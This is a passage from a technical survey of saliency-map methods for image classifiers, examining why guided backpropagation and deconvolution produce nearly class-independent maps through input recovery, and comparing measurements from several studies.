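The demonstration takes the transform of a photograph, keeps every phase but replaces every amplitude with a random one, and transforms back. The result is noisy but still shows the photograph's edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed it next to guided backpropagation and deconvolution pictures made with a random mixture of neurons as the selector, and the three look fairly similar. The random selector corresponds to the random amplitudes, and r to the phase.

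The Fourier result is much older than these networks. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, combined the phase of each of two images with the amplitudes of the other. Each result looked like the image that had supplied the phase. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979), in *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, had set all amplitudes to 1 and described the result as resembling the original with its fine detail emphasized and noise added. A photograph's amplitudes are normally much smaller for narrow stripes than for wide ones, so making them all equal strengthens the narrow stripes and therefore the edges. Edges form where many waves line up, and the phases determine where that happens, so the edges stay in place.

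The Fourier case also shows that a record can contain more information than a simple procedure reveals. Oppenheim and Lim started from the noisy image with all amplitudes set to 1, then repeatedly set everything outside the image's known frame to zero and restored the known phases. After 50 rounds, a 128 by 128 image was visually indistinguishable from the original. The phases had contained nearly everything about the image except its overall brightness scale, but transforming them back once showed mostly edges. Similarly, a trained decoder can use switches to rebuild colours that a deconvolution picture does not show.

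Phase preserves the edges in typical images, but not in every image. If an image is symmetrical and its phases are all zero, making all the amplitudes equal produces a single bright dot. Many different images also share the same phases, and the reconstruction in 50 rounds works only because the image's size is known and the image meets certain mathematical conditions. These exceptions are unusual among photographs.

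The comparison with Fourier phase fits gradient saliency less well than the other two methods. The random amplitudes are never negative. If half of them were, half of the waves would shift by a half turn, and the phase would no longer be preserved. Gradient saliency allows this kind of reversal, because the signal at an active unit can be positive or negative, depending on the selected neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that r dominates in all reversed networks, but their Fourier illustration includes only the two methods with the backward ReLU.

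### Why a detailed record does not settle the matter

These experiments make it plausible that the picture could depend mostly on the photograph, because r contains enough information to redraw the photograph. They do not show that the neuron has no influence. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that r could be the entire image, since the masks and switches can be computed from it. A program that takes a photograph and the word "dog" and outlines the dog also has the entire image available, but the word still determines which object it outlines.

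For gradient saliency the distinction can be written down. With r fixed, the map is

x̂ = M(r) · e

where M(r) is a matrix with one column for each neuron, and e picks out a column. If r is detailed, M(r) can change in detail from one photograph to the next. Whether two columns of the same matrix resemble each other is a separate question. In the small network worked through earlier, gradient saliency and guided backpropagation used the same mask, yet the maps for the two neurons were far more alike under guided backpropagation. That difference came entirely from the treatment of negative signals.

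Selecting one neuron can also be enough to specify a rough picture of a class, even without a record of an input photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox activated one class neuron at a time, set all the others to zero, and ran their inverse network, which uses neither masks nor switches. The results looked like averages of the images in each class, and some were recognizable. The inverse network had learned from photographs how to turn class scores into pixels, so this experiment does not test the three backward methods.

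To argue that the choice of neuron cannot matter, one therefore has to address the selector e itself. One could show by measurement that maps for different neurons are similar when the image is the same, or prove that the effect of e disappears as the signal travels back to the input. Nie and colleagues later gave such a proof for guided backpropagation, and for deconvolution with max pooling, in idealized networks with random weights.

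## Measured differences between the maps of different classes

Three research groups have measured how much a map changes when the backward pass starts from a different class neuron on the same photograph. All three found that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for different classes, while gradient maps differ clearly. Mahendran and Vedaldi had judged by eye that gradient maps barely change.

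### Three ways to compare two maps

Nie and colleagues used VGG-16 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they picked two class neurons at random, made a map for each, and computed the L2 distance between maps a and b:

√( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

The distance between maps of different classes, averaged over all the photographs, was much larger for gradient saliency than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution, both in the trained network and in a copy with random weights. In the trained network, deconvolution maps differed slightly more between classes than guided backpropagation maps did.

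Two classes drawn at random from 1,000 include the correct one for only about one photograph in 500, so nearly all of these distances are between maps for two objects that the photograph does not show.

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), also co-written by Vedaldi, puts a number on what was judged by eye in the 2016 paper. Rebuffi and colleagues used VGG-16 and one ImageNet photograph from each of 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they compared the map for the class the network ranked most probable with the map for the class it ranked least probable. In one example, these were "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and "black widow spider".

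They compared the maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The least probable class is not in the photograph, so they expected its map to be uninformative and considered a score near 0 ideal. Guided backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer they tested.

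For the gradient, the correlation depends on how the values at each position, such as those for red, green and blue, are combined into one number. Rebuffi and colleagues added them up and found a negative correlation. They explain that the network has learned to treat evidence for one of the two classes as evidence against the other. They do not report the correlation for Simonyan and colleagues' version, which keeps the largest absolute value.

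Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 ImageNet photographs. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches at matching positions and averages the results. For patches a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₐᵦ, the standard formula is

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)]

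where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. The methods that Sixt and colleagues class as failing, which include guided backpropagation and deconvolution, scored very close to 1. The others, including the plain gradient, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Study | Classes compared | Measure | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
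| Nie and colleagues | two at random | L2 distance | small | much larger |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | most and least probable | rank correlation | close to 1 | negative when summed over channels |
| Sixt and colleagues | correct and random | SSIM | very close to 1 | in the group from 0.4 to 0.8 |

The L2 result is the hardest to interpret, because the distance depends on the overall strength of the maps as well as their pattern. Nie and colleagues normalized each map so that its norm, or length, lay between 0 and 1, but this does not make all maps equally long. If guided backpropagation maps were generally shorter, the distances between them would be smaller even if the patterns changed just as much. For maps of length exactly 1, the distance depends only on the cosine:

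(L2 distance)² = 2 · (1 − cosine)

After normalization, the distance is 0 between identical maps, about 1.41 between unrelated maps and 2 between opposite maps. Rank correlation does not depend on a map's overall strength and leads to the same conclusion about guided backpropagation, so normalization is unlikely to explain that result.

Blank areas can raise the SSIM between two maps, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the maps are 60% the same. Where both maps are nearly blank, the constants dominate the formula and the patch scores close to 1. If half of the patches were blank in both maps and the rest were unrelated, the average would be about 0.5. The range from 0.4 to 0.8 shows that the maps differ, but some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both.

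### Conflicting accounts of the plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient map as "specific to a given image and class". Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) reported that it barely depends on the class. Later papers disagree about what Mahendran and Vedaldi found. Rebuffi and colleagues correctly describe the 2016 paper as showing that the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all tend to be insensitive to class, but they do not discuss how this fits with their own negative correlation for summed gradients. Nie and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the opposite finding. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) name only deconvolution and guided backpropagation as producing maps that stay almost the same across classes.

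*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) goes further and states that the 2016 paper proved gradient maps to be non-discriminative. The 2016 paper compared a few pictures by eye, which is not enough to prove this. The 2018 experiment tested a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a class score and divides it among the units below, layer by layer. In the version used there, each unit's share depends on its positive contribution to the unit above.

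Gu and colleagues made four LRP maps for each photograph, one for each of the three most probable classes and one for a random mixture of ten classes from the top 100. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the four maps looked almost identical. Sixt and colleagues later measured the difference between two classes' maps for a photograph containing both a cat and a dog. They scaled the VGG-16 LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" to run from 0 to 1, and the L1 norm of the difference was 0.000371. The 2016 paper lacked this kind of two-object photograph, although the result applies to LRP and not to the gradient.

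Gu and colleagues attribute their result to the ReLU masks and pooling switches. They argue that these determine the pattern because the same units receive a non-zero share of the score whichever class they select. They extend this explanation to gradient saliency, deconvolution and guided backpropagation.

The argument does not work for the gradient, because the same units can receive very different values. In the earlier small network, neurons A and B used the same mask, yet their gradient maps were (2, 0) and (0, 2). Sixt and colleagues also reject the masks and switches as the cause of class insensitivity.

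### When a gradient map can ignore the class

As noted earlier, the gradient map is linear in the selector e once the photograph is fixed, so the map for each class is one column of a matrix M(r). Sixt and colleagues write this matrix as a product. With Wₗ for the weights of layer l, Dₗ for its ReLU mask and eₖ for the selector of class k, the map is

mₖ = W₁ᵀD₁ · W₂ᵀD₂ · … · Wₙᵀ · eₖ

Pooling switches add more fixed matrices to the product. For VGG-16, M(r) has 1,000 columns, each containing 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in the image.

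The map can be completely independent of the class only if every column of the matrix is a multiple of a single pattern p, so that mₖ = λₖp and the matrix has rank 1. If this were true, a small change δ to the pixels would change the score for class k by mₖ · δ = λₖ(p · δ). The changes in all 1,000 scores would depend on the single number p · δ, each at its own fixed rate λₖ. A small change could then favour the class with the largest λ or the one with the smallest, but no class in between.

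Simonyan and colleagues obtained different images for different classes by activation maximization. This is evidence that the class gradients were not parallel at every step, because parallel gradients would have produced much the same image for most classes. Sixt and colleagues likewise state that the gradient does not converge to a rank-1 matrix, unlike methods that multiply only non-negative matrices.

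The gradients could still be almost parallel. As before, let each map be the sum of a shared part c and a part dₖ of its own. If the dₖ all have the same length and are at right angles to c and to one another, the cosine between any two maps is

|c|² / (|c|² + |d|²)

The cosine between two classes' maps is 0.5 if the shared part is as long as each class's own part, 0.9 if it is three times as long, and 0.99 if it is ten times as long. Even at 0.99, the network could classify well, because the softmax ignores anything that changes all the scores equally. The linearity argument therefore rules out complete insensitivity but does not determine how similar the maps are.

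The negative correlation that Rebuffi and colleagues found for summed gradients could come from a single pattern that appears with opposite signs for the two classes. The network would then treat the classes very differently, but maps that show only magnitudes would be identical. A large shared part with the same sign for both classes would not easily explain the result, because it would raise the correlation.

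None of this applies to guided backpropagation or deconvolution, because the backward ReLU makes the map a non-linear function of e. Their maps can therefore be nearly the same for every class even if the true gradients point in quite different directions.

### How the eye and the numbers can both be right

The two small maps from the earlier discussion of visual judgment, (3, −2, 0, 0) and (−2, 3, 0, 0), show how much the measured difference depends on the method of comparison. The table compares them directly, by magnitude, and after averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels, as a blur would. The L2 distances are for maps scaled to length 1.

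| Comparison | Cosine | Rank correlation | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed values | −0.92 | −1 | 1.96 |
| Magnitudes | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Signed values, averaged in pairs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same two maps are almost opposite, quite similar or identical, depending on the comparison.

Keeping or discarding the signs of the values does not fully explain the dispute. Mahendran and Vedaldi rescaled each value with an S-shaped curve that turned zero into mid-grey, so positive and negative values remained distinguishable in their pictures. On the other side, Sixt and colleagues note that gradient maps usually show the sum of the colour channels' absolute values, which removes the signs. If their test followed this practice, the gradient maps for two classes differed even without the signs.

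A better explanation is that the maps differ in fine detail but emphasize the same area. Suppose that the gradients for two classes are independent random numbers from the same normal distribution with mean zero inside the main object, and are zero outside it. The signed maps then have a cosine similarity of about 0. If the maps show magnitudes, the cosine rises to 2/π, or about 0.64, because both are positive in the same area. Averaging the magnitudes over increasingly large blocks of pixels brings the cosine close to 1. A viewer would therefore see the same grainy patch on the object in both maps, even though the individual gradients within it are independent.

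Real gradient maps are not pure noise, so this example only shows that the two findings are compatible. It also fits the 2016 observation that gradient saliency emphasizes the main object whichever class neuron starts the backward pass. L2 distance and rank correlation compare individual pixels, and SSIM compares small patches, so all three respond to fine detail that a viewer can hardly judge. Blurring the magnitudes of the gradient maps for two classes before correlating them would test the explanation directly. A correlation near 1 would support Mahendran and Vedaldi's impression, and a low one would count against it. The three studies do not report such a test.

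The choice of network may matter too. The house experiment used AlexNet, whereas Nie et al. and Rebuffi et al. measured VGG-16, and Sixt et al. used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on tiny images. AlexNet's class gradients might be closer to parallel, although nothing in these studies suggests that they are.

### Maps can differ without being informative

Nie and colleagues found a large distance between the gradient maps of different classes even in the network with random weights. A class neuron in an untrained network does not detect any kind of object. Its gradient looks like random noise, and two neurons have different maps only because their random weights differ. Each map still correctly shows which small changes to the pixels would raise that neuron's output, but a viewer cannot learn from it what the neuron detects.

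A trained network's gradient maps may differ partly for the same reason. Making maps for a single class on two almost identical photographs would help check this. If an invisible change to the photograph altered the map as much as a change of class did, a viewer could not tell which differences were due to the class. None of the three class comparisons includes this baseline, so the distances show that the neuron affects the gradient map, but not how much a person could learn from that effect.

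Mahendran and Vedaldi claimed that the choice of neuron has little effect on the picture. This holds for guided backpropagation and deconvolution, but it is too strong for the plain gradient. Their conclusion that the pictures characterize neurons poorly may still be right for all three methods. For the gradient, this would be because the pictures for different neurons differ in fine detail that people cannot interpret.

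### Newer measurements on activation-based maps

Many newer methods stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. The best known, Grad-CAM, computes the gradient of a class score at the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions, which gives one weight for each feature map. It then sums the feature maps using these weights, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. The resulting map is a smooth patch with no fine detail, so comparing the maps of different classes mostly tests whether the highlighted region moves.

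*CASE* tests Grad-CAM and four related methods on ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large, using photographs that each network classified correctly. For each photograph, it selects the top 5% of pixels in each of the maps for the network's first- and second-ranked classes, then measures how much the two selections overlap. A method passes on a network if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which does not assume a normal distribution, indicates that the median overlap is below 50%.

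On ImageNet, the five methods passed in 10 of 20 cases. All five passed on DenseNet-201, but only one passed on ResNet-50 and only one on VGG-19. Grad-CAM failed on every network except DenseNet-201.

Failing the test means only that the evidence did not put the median overlap below half. It does not establish that the methods produce nearly identical maps for different classes, as the paper says many of them do. Passing is not a high standard either, since a method could pass with an overlap of 45%, about nine times the overlap expected between two random selections of 5% of the pixels.

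The result also depends on which classes are compared. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the most and least probable classes and found a negative correlation for Grad-CAM on VGG-16. *CASE* compared the two most probable classes, and Grad-CAM failed on the similar VGG-19. The two most probable classes are often closely related, so some of the overlap is legitimate.

A method's class sensitivity in this test also depends on the layer. The DenseNet-201 results came from its last convolutional layer, where on average fewer than 20 channels were active for each class. With the same photographs and network, four of the five methods failed when the test used the final normalization layer, where about 1,050 channels were typically active.

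*CASE* also introduces a method, of the same name, that removes what similar classes share. For a target class u, it finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with u and averages their gradients at the chosen layer. Let γ be the gradient for u and γ̄ the average for the other three. The method subtracts the part of γ that points along γ̄:

γ⊥ = γ − (γ · γ̄ / |γ̄|²) · γ̄

It then weights the feature maps by γ⊥, sums them, and keeps the positive values. For example, if γ = (3, 1) and γ̄ = (2, 0), then γ⊥ = (0, 1), which keeps only the direction that the confused classes do not share. This method passed on all four networks and on both DenseNet-201 layers. Using one, five or ten confused classes instead of three made little difference.

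The subtraction would leave nothing if γ and γ̄ were exactly parallel. The paper checks for this by computing the ratio of the length of γ⊥ to the length of γ for 4,774 maps, and no ratio fell below 0.0001. This agrees with the linearity argument, but it is weak evidence of a large difference between classes, because a ratio of 0.0001 corresponds to an angle of less than 0.01 degrees. The check also applies only to the chosen layer. Every class gradient must still pass through the same earlier layers to reach the pixels, which could make the differences larger or smaller.

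Maps that were more sensitive to class did not always identify the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. On VGG-19, removing the top 5% of pixels in the new method's maps lowered the network's confidence by an average of 0.132, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM, one of the methods that failed the class comparison on that network. The paper suggests that pixels supporting several classes at once can matter more to the network's confidence than pixels that distinguish one class from another.

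*CASE* limits its conclusions to convolutional networks. Vision transformers split an image into tokens instead of computing convolutional feature maps, so making the same comparison on them would require adapting these methods.

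## Why rectified backward passes rebuild the input

Nie and colleagues attribute the class insensitivity of guided backpropagation to input recovery, in which the backward pass approximately copies the photograph or a filtered version of it. They prove this for networks with random weights. The neurons of such a network have not learned to detect anything, so any resemblance between a map and the photograph must come from the backward rule and the layout of the network.

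### One patch and many random filters

The proof starts with a small network that has a convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. Every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Let y be one patch of the photograph, written as a list of p numbers, and let wᵢ be the i-th filter. Vᵢ is the weight that connects filter i, at this patch, to the selected class neuron. On the backward pass, Vᵢ is also the signal that reaches the filter's ReLU. The three methods then write the following sums into the patch's position:

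- Gradient saliency: Σ Vᵢ · [wᵢ · y > 0] · wᵢ
- Deconvolution: Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ
- Guided backpropagation: Σ max(Vᵢ, 0) · [wᵢ · y > 0] · wᵢ

Guided backpropagation therefore sums the filters that fired on the patch, with weights that are never negative. Each filter has a component along the patch and a component perpendicular to it. Only the first determines whether the filter fires, because the second contributes nothing to wᵢ · y. The perpendicular components of the filters that fired are therefore as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and over many filters they cancel. The components along the patch add up, because they are positive for every filter that fired.

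A small example uses four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). On the patch (2, 0), the first two are active, and their sum is (2, 0). On the patch (0, 2), the first and third are active, and their sum is (0, 2). The sum of the active filters reproduces each patch, even though no single filter resembles either one.

For normally distributed weights, the average of [w · y > 0] · w over all filters, counting the inactive ones as zero, is

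(c / √(2π)) · y/|y|

or about 0.4c in the direction of the patch. The average of max(V, 0) is also about 0.4c. Since V and w are independent, each filter contributes c²/(2π) · y/|y| on average. The selected class does not appear in this expression. Its weights V differ from those of any other class, but once the backward ReLU has removed the negative ones, the rest have the same average for every class.

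Nie and colleagues corrected this proof and thank Leon Sixt, later the first author of *When Explanations Lie*, for finding an error. The outline in their main text still gives a constant four times larger than the full proof, but the difference doesn't matter because they rescale every map at the end.

### From patches to the whole photograph

The sum for each patch has the direction of y but not its length, since y/|y| always has length 1. For example, a high-contrast patch (3, 4) and a faint one (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). Guided backpropagation then puts all the patches back in their places and adds them where they overlap. Apart from a constant, the value at pixel m is

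xₘ · Σ 1/|yⱼ|

where the sum runs over the patches yⱼ that contain the pixel.

Nie and colleagues get from here to "approximately x" by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the borders of the image. Real photographs don't satisfy the first assumption, because a patch of plain background close to the average colour is much shorter than a patch of striped fur. The predicted picture is therefore the photograph with its local strength evened out, so faint areas come out stronger relative to the rest. Edges stay where they were, because every value keeps its sign and neighbouring pixels, which share most of their patches, have nearly the same multiplier.

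Unequal patch lengths make the approximation less accurate, but they don't affect the argument about classes. The multiplier depends only on the photograph, so the picture is the same for every class neuron.

### Why the other two methods produce noise

In the gradient's sum, V can be negative as well as positive, and its average is zero. The filters that fired still tend to resemble the patch, but about half of them get negative weights, so the patch cancels out. Deconvolution uses only positive signals, but it also includes filters that did not fire. The average of all the filters is zero, so the patch cancels out there too.

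Nie and colleagues prove that both maps are approximately normally distributed noise. For the gradient, they find a small term in the covariance that depends on the image, and they argue that it is negligible in a large image. The term appears only because the proof mistakenly treats an inactive filter as if the ReLU projected it onto the plane perpendicular to the patch. The mask replaces an inactive filter with zero, so the covariance of each filter's contribution, V · [w · y > 0] · w, is c⁴/2 times the identity matrix and does not depend on the image.

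"Noise" here means that the map looks like neither the photograph nor any object. The gradient map of a random network is still a correct derivative and still differs between classes. Without max pooling, deconvolution uses no information from the photograph, so its map contains no trace of the image at all.

Adding a max-pooling layer makes deconvolution behave much like guided backpropagation. The pooling switches send each signal to the unit that had the largest output in its window. ReLU outputs are never negative, so that unit nearly always has a positive output if any unit in the window does. The switches therefore have much the same effect as the ReLU mask that deconvolution lacks, and deconvolution adds up mostly filters that fired, with positive weights.

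Max-pooling switches are an imperfect way to pick out the filters that fired, because a switch still selects a unit in windows where none fired. On average, a filter that did not fire is negatively correlated with its patch, so including it subtracts from the reconstruction. Nie and colleagues suggest that such cases cause the texture seen throughout deconvolution images.

A test of these predictions used a photograph of a tabby cat and a network with random weights, whose 256 filters each covered 7 by 7 pixels in 3 color channels and moved 2 pixels at a time. Guided backpropagation reproduced the cat, while gradient saliency and deconvolution gave noise. With max pooling added, deconvolution also showed the cat, guided backpropagation still reproduced it, and gradient saliency still gave noise.

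### How many filters it takes

The cancellation requires many filters, and the number depends on the patch size. Nie and colleagues give an upper bound on this number that grows in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of values in the patch and ε is the acceptable error. For an error of 0.1, the bound is a few thousand for 3 by 3 by 3 filters and nearly 15,000 for 7 by 7 by 3 filters, but 256 of the larger filters were enough to show the cat.

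Overlapping patches account for much of this difference. For one patch, the ratio of the recovered signal to the leftover noise is about (1/π) · √(N/p). A pixel that lies in k patches receives k separate estimates, which raises the ratio to

(1/π) · √(Nk/p)

Nk is the number of hidden units that receive a given colour value of the image, and p is the number of colour values that each unit receives. With filters 7 pixels wide and steps of 2 pixels, k averages 12.25. The table gives this estimate for the networks that Nie and colleagues tried. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the whole image, so there is one patch.

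| Random network | Units per colour value | Colour values per unit | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 256 filters | 3,136 | 147 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 784 | 147 | 0.7 |
| Fully connected, 4,096 units, 224-pixel image | 4,096 | 150,528 | 0.05 |
| Fully connected, 70,000 units, 64-pixel image | 70,000 | 12,288 | 0.8 |

In the experiments, the fully connected network with 4,096 units produced pure noise under all three methods, as expected from the ratio of 0.05. Nie and colleagues then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and added hidden units. The guided backpropagation picture improved, but even with 70,000 units they judged it worse than the picture from a convolutional network with only 64 filters.

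According to the estimate in the table, those two pictures should be about equally noisy. The convolutional picture may look better because it starts from a sharper photograph and evens out the strength of its patches, which makes faint detail easier to see. A single patch the size of the whole image gets no such adjustment. The comparison still supports the claim that small filters are a large part of why guided backpropagation pictures look so good. A fully connected network would need an impractical number of units to match them.

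### Deeper random networks

Nie and colleagues extend the proof to deeper networks by treating everything above the first layer as a source of backward signals. If those signals are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, they can replace V, and the rest of the proof still holds. Each signal is a sum of many terms with random weights, so it is approximately normally distributed by the central limit theorem.

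One step in this extension is wrong for guided backpropagation, although correcting it strengthens the conclusion. To show that the signals centre on zero, Nie and colleagues assume that no single weight has a noticeable effect on whether its unit fires. But guided backpropagation can recover a patch only because these small effects add up over many filters. If they add up in the first layer, they add up in the higher layers too. When positive signals pass down through units that fired, the result leans toward the activations those units received on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation thus tends to rebuild each layer's activations as well as the photograph, and the signals that reach the first layer are more often positive at the filters that responded strongly. The picture therefore depends even less on the class than the published proof implies.

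For gradient saliency the approximation is harmless, because signals of both signs cancel the lean.

The results on deep random networks match the theory. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while gradient saliency still gave noise. A random ResNet-50 gave similar results, except for a grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues suspect that the texture comes from the network's skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to the output of a later layer, but they leave the question open.

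In the random VGG-16, a sharp outline of a cat's eyes and whiskers appears even for a neuron that detects nothing. A viewer would normally take that outline as a sign that the neuron detects cats. This is the most direct evidence that a convincing picture need not reflect anything a neuron has learned.

### The step to trained networks

Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so the proof does not cover the networks people want to understand. Nie and colleagues extend it with two more arguments.

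Many trained first-layer filters respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them, and the ReLU mask blocks it on the way back. Higher layers block more patches, so the backward pass recovers only some parts of the photograph. The patches that survive can also lose information. If the only filters are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the patch (3, 1) activates the first, and the map shows (1, −1), which preserves the contrast between the two pixels but not their brightness.

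Guided backpropagation pictures from a trained VGG-16 look much like the output of an edge detector. Nie and colleagues compared them with the output of a very simple detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The detector marked every difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, whereas guided backpropagation also removed some of the background. Training therefore affects the picture, and Nie and colleagues go too far when they say that these methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The learned filters determine which patches of the image survive, and the theory implies only that this selection does not depend on the class.

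Their second argument, meant to establish that independence, is the weakest part of the paper. Nie and colleagues plotted histograms of the incoming weights of two of the 4,096 neurons in fc1, the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, and found two nearly identical narrow bell curves. They infer that the maps of any two fc1 neurons are almost the same, so the map for a class is a weighted average of 4,096 copies of one picture and the weights make no difference.

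A histogram shows how many weights have each value but not which inputs they belong to, so two neurons can have identical histograms and respond to entirely different features. In the small network worked through earlier, neurons A and B have weights (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1). Their histograms are identical, but their gradient maps are at right angles. If similar histograms made maps insensitive to the class, gradient maps would be insensitive too, because every backward method uses the same weights. This contradicts what Nie and colleagues measured. Their formula also adds up separate maps for the fc1 neurons, but because of the backward ReLUs in the convolutional layers below, the map of a sum differs from the sum of the maps.

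The conclusion can hold under a weaker assumption. The signal that arrives at the last pooling layer, before it passes through any of those lower ReLUs, is a sum of the fc1 neurons' weight lists, each multiplied by the signal at that neuron. Suppose that every list contains a small part common to all 4,096 neurons and a part of its own that is ten times as long, with the separate parts at right angles. Any two neurons then have almost unrelated weights, with a cosine of 0.01.

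Suppose that a class sends a signal of +1 to a random half of these neurons and −1 to the others. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive half. As in the random mixture of neurons discussed earlier, the common part grows 2,048 times, while the separate parts grow only about 45 times. The cosine between the signals for two different classes is then about 0.98. Gradient saliency keeps the negative half too, so the common part cancels and the cosine stays near zero. This would produce the observed difference between the two methods even if no two fc1 neurons were alike.

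The proof does require a common part, which the histograms cannot show. This common part may come from the ReLU mask, which keeps only the neurons that fired, and the weights of those neurons point partly in the direction of the activations they received. Its size in a trained VGG-16 has to be measured. For trained networks, the evidence for class insensitivity therefore comes mainly from the measured distances between maps and from later experiments with partly trained networks, while the proof provides a plausible mechanism. Sixt and colleagues accept this mechanism for guided backpropagation, which they treat separately from the methods that fail because a long product of matrices converges.

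### How random are trained weights?

Researchers had already asked whether results about random networks apply to trained ones. Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, proposed that trained networks are "random-like", meaning that their weight matrices share certain overall properties with random ones, such as the distribution of their eigenvalues. This does not require the weights to be independent. They reported tests on AlexNet that supported the proposal.

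Arora and colleagues' reversed layer also multiplies by the transposed weights and applies a ReLU. They proved that running a sparse hidden layer h backward to generate an input, then passing that input forward, gives a result close to h. This reversal differs from the one in guided backpropagation pictures. They gave up on reconstructing the original input and sought only an input that leads to the same hidden layer. Their proof also covers at most three fully connected layers, so it offers little direct support for a claim about VGG-16's convolutions.

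Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) compared trained and random layers more directly in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear decoder to predict each input patch from the layer's output for that patch. They measured recovery with R², the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. They then replaced the layer's weights with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same patches.

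Training changed R² very little when averaged over a network's layers. Across nine ImageNet networks, the difference (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.006 in ResNet-18, with −0.029 in VGG-16. A random layer thus preserves about as much of its input as a trained one, and usually slightly more. It is therefore less surprising that a rule that rebuilds a random network's input also rebuilds much of a trained network's input.

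The averages, however, leave out differences that matter for the proof. Any weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, along a set of directions, called singular vectors. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one of these properties at a time from a trained layer to a random one. Copying the singular values lowered R² in all 13 networks they tested, including four trained on smaller images, while copying the singular vectors raised it in 11. The two effects partly offset each other, so a trained layer can have about the same R² as a random one even though its weights are quite different. Trained filters evidently favour some directions over others, which violates an assumption of the cancellation argument.

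The decoder is also more capable than a backward pass, because Spiridonov and colleagues fit it to each layer, whereas guided backpropagation has to use the transposed weights as they are. A high R² means the information is present in the layer's output, but not that guided backpropagation will display it.

### Replacing normal weights with isotropic ones

The cancellation argument works for any isotropic weight distribution, meaning one in which filters are equally likely to point in every direction, so the weights need not be normally distributed. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) uses this condition to extend the theory from guided backpropagation to any backward rule that removes negative terms. The framework covers layer-wise relevance propagation, the related deep Taylor decomposition, and RectGrad, which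 passes a signal down only where its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold.

The same argument extends to other backward rules, such as RectGrad. Let aᵢ be the non-negative weight that a backward rule gives to filter i, so the rule writes Σ aᵢ · wᵢ into the patch's position. In guided backpropagation, aᵢ depends on whether the filter fired. In RectGrad, it also depends on how strongly the filter fired. Both are functions of wᵢ · y, and the part of the filter at right angles to the patch does not affect that product. That part therefore still cancels, and the sum still points along the patch. Zheng and colleagues call this tendency alignment with the input. A threshold changes the picture's strength and noise, but not what it depicts.

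They test the theory with Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform weights. For patches of two values, independent Gaussian weights with equal variance meet the condition because they are isotropic. So do weights spread evenly around a ring centred on zero, even though no single weight is then normally distributed. Independent uniform weights are not isotropic, because they fill a square, which extends further toward its corners than toward its sides. The average of the active filters then differs from the direction of the patch by at most about 7 degrees, and by less in larger patches where no single value dominates. Small departures from isotropy should therefore cause little error.

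Trained filters can deviate from it much more, as in the example with only two edge filters. The sum of the active filters then points toward whichever part of the patch the filters can detect, and the theory still predicts a filtered version of the photograph.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the maps more favourably than Nie and colleagues do, as showing which information from the input the network used. This interpretation is reasonable for the trained VGG-16, where the surviving patches are those that activated learned filters. Comparing the maps from its successive layers could show where the network discards the background.

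The map may include information that the network does not use. A random VGG-16 recovers the whole photograph in fine detail, although it has not learned to use any of it. Its map shows which information passed through the layers. In a trained network, too, a filter may respond to a patch without any later layer using the response.

Even if the interpretation is right, it applies to the network as a whole and not to the selected neuron. In the small network worked through earlier, the guided backpropagation map for neuron A was (2, 1), although A depends only on the first pixel there. The map correctly shows that the network used both pixels, because neuron B depends on the second. But it is wrong as a picture of A, and a viewer who had only the map could not tell which pixel A ignores.

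## Why long chains of positive weights erase the choice of neuron

Input recovery explains why guided backpropagation, which deletes negative signals, gives nearly the same map for every class. Several later methods delete negative weights instead. Their maps are just as insensitive to the class, but for a different reason, which can be shown without assuming that the weights are random.

### Dividing a score among the pixels

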